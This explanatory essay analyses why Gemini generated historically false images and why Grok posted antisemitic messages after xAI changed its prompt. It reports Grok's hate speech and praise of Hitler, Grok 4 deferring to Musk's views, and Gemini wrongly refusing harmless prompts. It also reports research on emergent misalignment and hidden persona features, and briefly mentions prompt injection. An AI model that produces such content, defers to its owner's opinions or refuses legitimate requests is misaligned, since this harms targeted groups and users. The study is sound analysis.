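Ranking alone is unlikely to have caused the false images. It can only choose among pictures the generator has already drawn, and a generator that draws white people by default would rarely draw a Black soldier in a German uniform unless prompted to. Ranking also can't put words on signs. Google may have both ranked images and added words to prompts, but the added words explain more of what users saw and match what Solana's sources described.

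Whatever the mechanism was, it did not act on every request. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of six everyday subjects, including a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. Google had promised immediate improvements the day before, so it may already have been changing the system. If it wasn't, the correction was failing on the kind of open-ended request it was meant for.

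Google also admitted that Gemini had refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that the model had become "way more cautious" over time and had wrongly treated those prompts as sensitive. Users had complained that Gemini would not draw white men at all. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed those refusals to prompt rewriting too. Raghavan treated them as a separate fault, which seems more likely, since adding an ethnicity to a prompt changes the picture but doesn't normally prevent it. A safety check that reacted to any mention of race would explain the refusals better. Raghavan didn't explain how the model had grown more cautious over time when the feature was only three weeks old.

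He also reminded readers that all language models "hallucinate", or make things up. But if Google's system was adding words to prompts, "hallucination" is a poor description of the images of soldiers, because the error would have been in the prompt and Imagen 2 would have drawn what the prompt described.

### Four soldiers and four dog walkers

An invented example shows why one rule can be harmless for dog walkers and disastrous for soldiers. Suppose that a system draws four pictures for each request and picks a descriptor for each picture at random. Suppose also that each pick has a 75% chance of being false for a German soldier in 1943. All four pictures are accurate only if the system picks a suitable descriptor four times in a row:

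$$(1-0.75)^4 = 0.25^4 \approx 0.004$$

All four pictures are accurate for one in 256 requests, and on average three of the four are false. If the user asks for someone walking a dog, the same rule adds the same descriptors, but none of the pictures can be false, because people of every descent walk dogs.

Using the rule less often doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of a false descriptor falls to 10%, about a third of requests for four pictures of soldiers return at least one false picture, and the pictures of dog walkers lose most of their variety. To get four accurate soldiers 95% of the time, the chance would have to fall to about 1.3%, which would remove almost all of the correction.

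Recognising historical requests works far better. If the system identifies 95% of historical requests and leaves them unchanged, about 95% of all historical requests return four accurate pictures, and pictures of dog walkers stay as varied as before. This assumes that the image model draws historical people correctly when the request is unaltered.

### What happened in 756 historical cases

Wan, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption and measured the damage that diversity prompts do in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 because Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Both models are now old, but the experiment is still a useful record of how this kind of correction behaves.

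The DoFaiR test has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case is a group of participants in a historical event. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial or gender groups had taken part and which was the largest. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked each generator for the faces of representative participants, first with no diversity prompt and then with two different ones. In one, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, they asked for people "from diverse racial groups". In the other, from Bansal and colleagues, they asked the model to consider that anyone could have the role regardless of skin colour. They used software to find the faces in each picture and sort them into seven racial groups.

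The measure that matters most here is accuracy on the groups involved, which is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups are right, for a score of 71%. This scoring is generous, because a picture of the same event that showed only Black people would also score 71%.

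The researchers measured accuracy on the largest group in a similar way, and compared how many groups appeared with how many had taken part. They also calculated an F1 score, which combines false additions and omissions, and it rose and fell with accuracy. The table gives the race results for DALL·E 3, with the comparison of group counts converted into a number of groups.

| Prompt | Accuracy on groups involved | Accuracy on largest group | Extra groups per picture |
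|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity prompt | 64.9% | 77.4% | 1.3 |
| Bianchi prompt | 56.6% | 72.3% | 2.0 |
| Bansal prompt | 56.4% | 72.2% | 2.2 |
| Bianchi prompt with retrieved facts | 68.6% | 78.2% | 1.0 |
| Bansal prompt with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 81.1% | 1.0 |

DALL·E 3 got about three of the seven groups wrong in an average picture with a diversity prompt, and about two and a half without one. Even without the diversity prompt, OpenAI's hidden instructions might have caused some of the errors, but Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves without such instructions, did about as badly, at 63.7%. The software that classified the faces may also have caused some of the errors. Even so, an uncorrected image model is not a reliable source on who took part in historical events.

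When the researchers added diversity prompts, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%, a smaller drop than DALL·E 3's. DALL·E 3 follows instructions more closely, which may be why bad instructions reduced its accuracy more. Averaged over the two prompts, pictures became more racially diverse in 55% of cases, and in about a third of those accuracy did not fall, as some events did involve several groups.

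Wan and colleagues then tried to correct the pictures while keeping the diversity prompt. They first had a language model reason step by step before writing the DALL·E 3 prompt. Accuracy on the groups involved returned to between 63% and 65%, close to its original level. The reasoning sometimes correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event but then included a plan to change that, because the diversity instruction was still in force.

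Supplying facts worked better. The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages about the participants, had a language model work out who had been there, and added its conclusions to the prompt. This raised accuracy above that of the uncorrected model. When the language model answered without the Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 66% with one diversity prompt and 61% with the other.

The design somewhat favours the retrieval method, because DoFaiR took its correct answers from Wikipedia, the same source the method used, with a similar kind of search. Every case was also historical, and every request named the event. A commercial product must distinguish requests that call for historical facts, such as "a pope" or "a Viking", from those that don't, such as "a dog walker", and DoFaiR did not test that step.

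### Could Google have avoided it?

Google could probably have avoided the historically false images that made Gemini notorious. Testing a few dozen historical requests before launch would have shown that the generator drew Asian Founding Fathers, and this required no new method. Ars Technica suggested an obvious first fix, which was to add an instruction not to insert diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject.

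To catch Gemini's fault, Google needed to test it on requests to which the system should add nothing. OpenAI's system card describes an evaluation of the opposite case, which checked whether the system added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what proportions. A rewriter that added an ethnicity to every prompt, including those for medieval kings, could do well on that part of the evaluation.

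Solana's sources claimed that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, Google knew about the problem and released the feature anyway. But the sources were anonymous employees speaking to a critic of the company after a public humiliation, so their claim deserves some caution. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gave Platformer a less damning explanation. He called the problem solvable but "a lot of work", and thought the people responsible at Google probably hadn't had the resources to solve it properly in the time available.

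Google's competitors had not solved the problem either. Ars Technica had noticed a similar practice in Meta's image generator in December 2023, and users found that it also produced racially diverse Founding Fathers. OpenAI had needed repeated revisions to make the progress it had made. Ars Technica suggested that OpenAI's early mistakes attracted less attention because it was a relatively small company at the time.

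More careful processing also takes more time. In OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3, better instructions alone raised its score for following the company's guidelines on varied prompts from 60.8 to 64.0. Having a second language model revise each prompt raised the score to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because the second model would have made the service slower and more complicated. Looking up facts for every historical request would add a similar delay.

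Other designs would have failed on other requests. According to McKay, Adobe based the default ethnicity of people in its pictures on the location in the user's profile, and let any ethnicity in the request override it. This works quite well for a picture of dog walkers, and a user who asks for a white veterinarian gets one. But someone in Nairobi who asked for a German soldier of 1943 could still get a picture of a soldier who looked Kenyan, because the user's location has no bearing on who served in the German army.

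Mitchell preferred to correct the training data. A model trained on better-balanced pictures of doctors would need fewer words added to its prompts, which would lead to fewer historically false images of soldiers. But balanced data would not by itself teach a model who signed the Declaration of Independence, and the DoFaiR baselines suggest that image models are poor at getting such facts right.

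Some cases would be difficult for any design. The Washington Post pointed out that not all the pictures Gemini's critics mocked were clearly false. Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Several of the cardinals then considered likely to succeed Pope Francis were African, so a Black pope was plausible, but a female pope was not, because the Catholic Church bars women from the office. A system that treated every historical subject as all white would also make mistakes. An image generator has to account for how common something was as well as whether it ever happened, and then either show the typical case in all four pictures or include a rare one.

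### Pictures of people return

A few days after the pause, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in Barcelona that a well-intended feature had been applied "too bluntly". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) reported that he expected to relaunch the paused image generation within a couple of weeks, but the relaunch took six months.

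Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). The pictures now came from a newer model, Imagen 3. Google said in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would get the feature first, starting in English, and that it would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Free users still couldn't make pictures of people in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024), but got access later.

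Google credited the new version to technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. It didn't say whether the system still added descriptors to prompts, or how the system now distinguished historical requests from open-ended ones. Google's mention of better evaluation sets is consistent with the view that earlier testing had missed the problem.

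Google has since changed the design more fundamentally, so that Gemini models can draw pictures themselves instead of passing a prompt to Imagen. A 2025 guide for developers, *Generate & edit images using Gemini (aka "nano banana")*, recommends Gemini for pictures that need "world knowledge and reasoning" to fit their context, and Imagen for specialised work where image quality matters most. The change could remove a weak point of the 2024 system, in which Gemini had information about the Second World War but Imagen drew the soldier. It doesn't guarantee accurate pictures, because a developer can still give a bad instruction to a model that has the relevant information, as the step-by-step experiment with DALL·E 3 showed.

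In Balestri's tests of January 2026, the people in Google's pictures for open-ended requests were almost all white, a large change from February 2024. The white default had returned, although Krawczyk had promised to keep showing a range of people in response to such requests. Google may have dropped the old correction, or its newer models may respond to it differently.

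## Why did Grok post antisemitic messages after xAI retuned it?

xAI blamed a software change that added old instructions to the version of Grok that replies on X. The timing fits, and the change probably did set off the worst posts. But a few lines about being engaging and unafraid to offend would be unlikely to make other chatbots praise Hitler, so Grok's training probably played a part too. xAI has released too little information for outsiders to say how large a part.

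### From a complaint to an apology

Changes to Grok's prompt had already embarrassed xAI by the summer of 2025. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

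In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and said xAI would then train on the result. On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, which he described as politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that the replies included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that exposure to second-hand smoke wasn't real. Other users suggested Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

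On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The next day, Grok told users that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios, and linked them to political themes that "some view as subversive". The same day, it also wrote that cuts to weather services by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods, so it had not simply adopted Musk's politics. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* that the new lines in Grok's public system prompt appeared only on Sunday 6 July, at 7:01 pm Eastern time, a day after these posts.

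At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's replies on X, and the worst posts followed on Tuesday. In one, Grok claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the floods. It took her supposed name from a troll's account and commented on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. NPR reported that when users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with many stereotypes about Jews. When another user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later recommended the methods of the Holocaust.

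xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims that Tuesday. At 3:13 pm Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the code change, it switched off Grok's replies on X. Musk wrote on Wednesday that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI published its apology and a longer explanation on 12 July.

### The instructions that xAI blamed

The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation in full. According to xAI, the code change had added "deprecated" instructions to the text that Grok read before replying. Deprecated instructions are ones that a company has retired but may still have in its code. xAI said the problem was independent of the underlying language model, which had not changed but was receiving different input.

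To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to check whether the behaviour stopped, and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had shown in a thread, including hate speech.

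The table compares the added instructions with the lines xAI published before and after the posts. The later lines come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

| Subject | Public prompt, 6 July | Instructions added by the code change | Public prompt after the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing offence | Make politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" | Don't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct | Make politically incorrect claims if "empirical evidence" supports them |
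| The media | Assume that subjective viewpoints are biased | Don't "blindly defer" to the media or mainstream authority | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media and X users are biased |
| The user's tone | No such line reported | Reflect the tone of the post and be engaging | Ignore demands for a partisan answer if necessary |

In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that makes videos about AI, described the prompt that xAI called a mistake as "surprisingly similar to the intended one". Its instructions on offence and the media had much the same aim as those xAI had deliberately published the day before. The main difference was that the mistaken prompt also told Grok to copy the user's tone.

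The added lines were plausibly old ones. The prompt that xAI published in May already described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, and the same words appear in the list of deprecated instructions. But the match doesn't show how the old lines came back into use.

Outsiders can't check the ablations either. xAI didn't say how many replies it had generated, how often they were hostile, or how much hostility remained after it removed each line. It said it normally tests the underlying model and then the finished bot, including with simulated X users of different kinds, but it didn't explain how the change of 7 July had got past these tests. In August it told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. Senator Jacky Rosen, who had led a letter asking for an explanation, later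 said xAI had not answered any of the letter's questions, according to her office.

### How a hostile thread can lead to a hostile reply

Grok predicted each word of a reply from xAI's instructions, the thread on X and the user's question together. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models like Grok don't precisely understand their system prompts. In pretraining text, insults usually follow insults. Post-training teaches the model to stay polite anyway, but an instruction to reflect the tone of a post works against that training.

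An invented example shows how the pieces could combine. Suppose that a model can reply either as a careful assistant or as a provocateur, and that the odds of the provocateur start at 1 to 1,000. The instructions about causing offence multiply those odds by 20. A hostile thread, combined with the instruction to reflect its tone, multiplies them by 50:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 20 \times 50 = 1$$

At odds of 1, the provocateur writes half of the replies. That share falls to about 5% if the company removes the instructions about offence, and to about 2% if it keeps them but the thread is friendly. Each factor looks fairly harmless when tested alone, so a company that tests its bot mainly on polite questions could miss the problem.

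Suppose another company's model starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 for the provocateur. With the same instructions and the same hostile thread, the provocateur would write only about 1% of its replies. Ablations would identify the same lines in both models, but they would not explain why the first was so much easier to influence. xAI's finding that three lines mattered therefore doesn't rule out a problem in the model itself.

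A hostile reply from Grok can also make its next one worse, because the reply becomes part of the thread that Grok is supposed to match. Some users noticed this and kept going. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

### Posts that nobody asked for

The historian Angus Johnston wrote that the explanations from xAI and Musk were "easily falsified". He said Grok had introduced the antisemitism in one of the most widely shared examples. Nobody had posted anything bigoted earlier in the thread, and several users objected without effect, according to *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget also noted that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

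This is a strong objection to Musk's claim that Grok had been too eager to please. A bot that simply agreed with users should have backed down when they objected, but Grok told its critics that "truth ain't always comfy". It is a weaker objection to xAI's account, because an instruction not to fear causing offence could affect replies in any thread. In the invented example, 2% of replies in friendly threads still come from the provocateur, which would add up to many replies for a bot that answers large numbers of people. But xAI's explanation focused on Grok's tendency to follow earlier posts, which can't explain bigoted replies in threads where no earlier post was bigoted.

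The context varied from post to post. Grok praised Hitler in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content. It used the name "MechaHitler" in reply to a trick question, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *No Grok No*, though he thought no other chatbot would have responded that way. Mowshowitz also warned that messages to Grok can contain hidden instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that prompted a reply. In August 2026, Grok blamed planted text for another set of false posts, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

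Hidden instructions could explain individual screenshots, but they are less likely to explain the reply about the surname, because Grok kept defending it in replies to several users.

### Was the "politically incorrect" line to blame?

Many people suspected the line about politically incorrect claims, since xAI had added it two days before the posts and removed it the day they appeared. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains the dangers of AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new prompt was more aggressive than the one from two months earlier. The New York Times also found in a test that Grok's political answers moved to the right that month, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

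The dates don't fit this explanation well. Grok made its claims about Jewish film executives on 5 July, a day before the line appeared. The line was public for about 31 hours before the code change, and according to the reports, Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, after the change. So Grok could produce antisemitic replies without the line, and the line alone doesn't seem to have produced the worst ones. Both points assume that xAI published the line when it began using it. The Verge noted that xAI could also have made changes it didn't publish.

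Mowshowitz was very confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, also doubted that the line was the cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said he would expect a company to prevent hate speech through post-training, or with a separate model that checks replies before they go out. He said that relying on one system prompt alone to hold Grok back would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape.

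Another edit to the prompt may have mattered more. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, pointed out that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results, which it looks up while writing a reply. Without that warning, Grok could more easily repeat a conspiracy theory from X as fact. xAI's later prompt told Grok to assume that X users' subjective views were biased, which suggests that the company also saw this problem.

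xAI soon brought the "politically incorrect" line back. In the prompt that it published after the apology, such claims had to be well substantiated "with empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The earlier wording had left Grok to decide what counted as substantiated, and its standard was low. On 5 July, when a user asked whether its remarks about subversive themes in Hollywood were true, it had replied that "extensive critiques" substantiated them. A demand for empirical evidence makes that kind of answer harder to justify, although a model that trusts bad sources can still find some bad statistics.

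Reports disagree about whether xAI kept the line permitting Grok to be politically incorrect in the prompt for Grok 4, the model it launched on 9 July. Willison was surprised to find the original wording there two days later. In mid-July, Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI seemed to have removed the line, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it still there. xAI kept several prompt files and edited them often, so the two reports may describe different files. Either way, xAI evidently didn't regard the line as the main cause of the antisemitic messages.

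### Did training on X posts do it?

xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X. Messing said that a model that has seen hateful text in pretraining can imitate it, and that such text might have become more common in xAI's data as X relaxed its moderation. But without seeing the data he couldn't tell, and a gradual drift would not explain why Grok became so much worse after a single update. He thought that some change in training was still a likelier cause than one line in the prompt. He said this before xAI had described the code change, however.

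A quick round of post-training would fit the dates better than a drift in pretraining. Musk had asked for "divisive facts" 17 days before the posts, and post-training can take less time than that. Walls thought Musk's own messages suggested some retraining, and Mowshowitz was willing to assume it unless a better explanation turned up. In its statement, xAI did not mention new training or indicate that it had trained the model on the replies to Musk.

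Reports at the time also said that only the public Grok on X had malfunctioned, while the version used in private conversations behaved normally. If both ran on the same model, new training should have affected the private version too, so the difference supports xAI's claim that the cause was in the X bot's code. This evidence isn't conclusive, because private users weren't asking questions in hostile threads.

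### The hypothesis of a persona shift

Some observers suggested that training Grok to be less left-wing had changed its whole character. They based this on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappears if the trainers present the same code as material for a security course.

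The usual explanation is that a model learns to write as many kinds of character, called personas, and that training can shift it towards some of them. Someone who secretly writes dangerous code resembles a malicious or sarcastic character more than a competent assistant. According to the account summarised in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on such code therefore moves the model towards those characters, and it takes on their other habits too.

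Goedecke's *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard* applied this idea to xAI's correction. Moderately right-wing opinions may sit close to much more extreme ones in a model's training text, so ratings that reward the first can also bring in the second. Goedecke guessed that post-training had pushed Grok too far, because the posts seemed too extreme for a system prompt to have caused them. His explanation is a hypothesis, and none of the emergent misalignment experiments described here tested Grok.

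Goedecke also thought that Google had similarly pushed Gemini into an odd part of its "personality space". That comparison is less convincing, because words added to prompts can explain the pictures of soldiers without any change in the model's character.

Later experiments make the hypothesis more plausible in some respects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Versions of it trained on four unrelated kinds of harmful data shared a pattern of internal activity that the original model already had. Blocking the pattern during harmful training cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the share to as much as 45.4%. An ordinary assistant can therefore contain a nasty persona before anything brings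 it out.

Other evidence suggests that training on offensive posts alone may not explain Grok's antisemitic messages. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on human-written documents related to the harmful personas did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training them on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. If this result carries over to Grok, raw posts from X would probably not have been enough, but example answers built from users' "divisive facts" might have been.

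Training and prompts can also work together. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests of models that had acquired a Hitler persona in earlier training. With no system prompt, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. The figure rose to 69% with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" and fell to zero with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Neither instruction mentions Hitler or politics, and their different effects would have been hard to predict. The deprecated instructions also told Grok that it could be humorous, although that line was not among the three xAI blamed.

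The prompt and Grok's training together would explain more than either alone. The posts grew much worse within a day of the code change, which points to the prompt, because a persona that training had made dominant would presumably have appeared everywhere. But similar instructions probably wouldn't have had such an effect on most chatbots, which suggests that Grok was unusually susceptible to them. The reason could be a recent round of post-training, weak safety training from the start, or too much extremist writing in the pretraining data. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

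### Musk's two extremes

Musk also blamed what the foundation model had learned. On 12 July, after hours of trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "mechahitler" and a left-wing caricature, which he named with a string of insults.

This seems to conflict with xAI's statement of the same day, which called the cause independent of the underlying model. Both can be true if xAI meant only the trigger. The code change would explain why the posts began on 8 July, and a weakness in the foundation model would explain why a few lines of text had such an extreme effect. Deleting the lines would then have removed the trigger without fixing the weakness.

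A day later Musk offered an explanation for the weakness. He wrote that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense, with little in between, as Maginative reported. If he is right, a prompt that pushes a model away from one kind of nonsense may push it toward the other, because a prompt mainly selects among ways of writing that the model has already learned. Ceron and colleagues did find more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training data they studied. But Musk gave no evidence that there is little in between, and the claim is doubtful, because news agencies, encyclopedias and court rulings provide a great deal of text that doesn't read like either kind.

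Roon, a pseudonymous AI engineer whose posts Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that assistants sound mildly left-liberal because they write like Wikipedia and news articles. A developer can prompt such a model to be right-wing, but it keeps its underlying habits of style and outlook, and the result is "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Roon thought careful post-training could do better, starting with thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions.

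Musk presented a choice between a prompt and a new foundation model, which leaves out this middle course. To take it, xAI would have had to write down what a good answer to a sensitive question looks like, and the terms "politically incorrect" and "truth-seeking" don't specify that.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it also tended to look up Musk's views before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

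Grok 4 did not always search for Musk's views. When another user asked the same question, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support rather than whom "you" support, it ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments, although he had asked for one word. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not on harmless matters such as the best type of mango.

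Willison thought it unlikely that Grok 4 had a hidden instruction to follow Musk, because it readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk's views. His best guess was that Grok 4 "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when a question asked for its own. The difference between questions worded with "you" and with "one" supports this, since only "you" asks for Grok's own view. But it doesn't rule out that post-training had rewarded agreement with Musk, which wouldn't appear in a prompt.

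On 15 July, xAI gave an explanation that matched Willison's. According to the company, Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If this explanation is right, the deference to Musk was an inherited bias, even though it looked just like one its owner had ordered.

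Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* suggested that the same tendency led to the posts of 8 July. A model imitating Musk could exaggerate his provocative style and political views beyond what he would say himself. Around that time, the Grok account answered a question about Musk's past in the first person, as if it were Musk. Walls took this as a sign that xAI was running Grok 4 on X before its official launch. If so, the X bot and the private Grok were different models, and we could infer much less about the cause from the private one's good behaviour. But a single odd reply is weak evidence, and xAI's list of the added instructions contains nothing about Musk.

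The July posts also caused a new fault in Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler". Goedecke had warned that a model that searched for itself would read that it was a Nazi and might act accordingly, and that news coverage would strengthen the association when it entered later training data. Willison reported that xAI told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Those instructions dealt with the searches, but not with the coverage that later models might learn from.

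## Did retuning change Grok's politics?

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test of how far xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt had shifted the chatbot's political answers. The article, *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, drew on thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025).

### Forty-one questions under old prompts

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers use a model directly. According to The Decoder, they repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, which in effect recreated older versions of the bot.

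Under the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the article quoted by FlowingData, a statistics site.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok wouldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. According to The Decoder, several studies support the earlier reply on right-wing violence that Musk had complained about, so the new prompt seems to have moved Grok away from the evidence on this question.

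Some answers on social issues moved right too. On 8 July, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. Three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On another occasion, a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, which is one of his main concerns, WBUR reported.

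### What the prompts left in place

The newspaper also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral than the public bot's and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder. Most chatbots lean somewhat left on political questionnaires, so resembling them is not quite the same as being neutral. xAI's prompts had evidently covered an inherited skew that was still in the model and reappeared when the prompts were absent.

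This helps explain why one instruction can have very different effects on different questions. As in the childcare example, a fourfold push to the right turns an 80 to 20 split into an even one. But the same push only moves a 98 to 2 split to about 92 to 8. A developer who writes a prompt strong enough to balance the more lopsided question will push the other far to the right.

But this can't explain why a third of the answers moved left. xAI's prompts never mentioned abortion or taxes, so Grok had to infer what "politically incorrect" and distrust of the media implied for each subject. It may have inferred a general distrust of authority, which in the United States goes with both right-wing opposition to business regulation and left-wing opposition to abortion bans. This is a guess, and it would fit much of the pattern but not the answers on discrimination.

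The reporters' method isolates the effect of the prompt well, provided that the underlying model stayed the same throughout. Because it depends on an unchanged model, it can't detect any retraining that xAI did between May and July. The reporters also tested xAI's published prompts without the hostile threads that Grok reads on X or the old instructions that xAI later blamed for the antisemitic posts.

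Other evidence suggests the older lean persisted. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer on how Americans perceive chatbots' answers to contentious political questions. The Americans surveyed judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. This is compatible with the newspaper's findings if they rated answers Grok wrote without the X bot's prompt. The Decoder reported that a later Washington Post test also found Grok gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones.

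Conservatives were still complaining about Grok that autumn. In November, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a California ballot on new congressional districts and asked how to fill it in. Grok said it couldn't vote on anyone's behalf, then recommended "yes", the Democrats' side. This is one anecdote from a partisan site, but it shows that the July prompts hadn't made Grok reliably conservative.

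### Twenty role-plays

In 2026, researchers tested newer versions of Grok with more elaborate methods. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political role-plays. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the police say that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Over four stages, the model has to weigh safety against privacy, name what it won't give up, and respond to being wrongly flagged as a suspect.

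Three AI judges scored each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five counted as left-wing, such as egalitarianism and openness to difference, and five as right-wing, such as respect for tradition and individual responsibility. The overall score adds them up:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,(s_i - 10)$$

Here s_i is a trait's score and w_i is its weight, which is positive for left-wing traits and negative for right-wing ones. The weights are all close to 1 in size and balance each other, so the total runs from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

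Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.81, slightly right of zero, but its scores varied widely from one role-play to another, with a standard deviation of 30.83. With only 20 role-plays, that is too much variation to rule out a true average of zero:

$$t = \frac{-7.81}{30.83/\sqrt{20}} \approx -1.1$$

An average this far from zero would arise by chance about 27% of the time. However, zero may not be the right standard. When Khetan and Khetan had the judges score a deliberately balanced response as a check, it averaged +15.5. Grok's average is about 3.4 standard errors to the right of that, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The check used only one response, so it can't locate the true centre precisely, but it suggests that the published scores place every model too far left.

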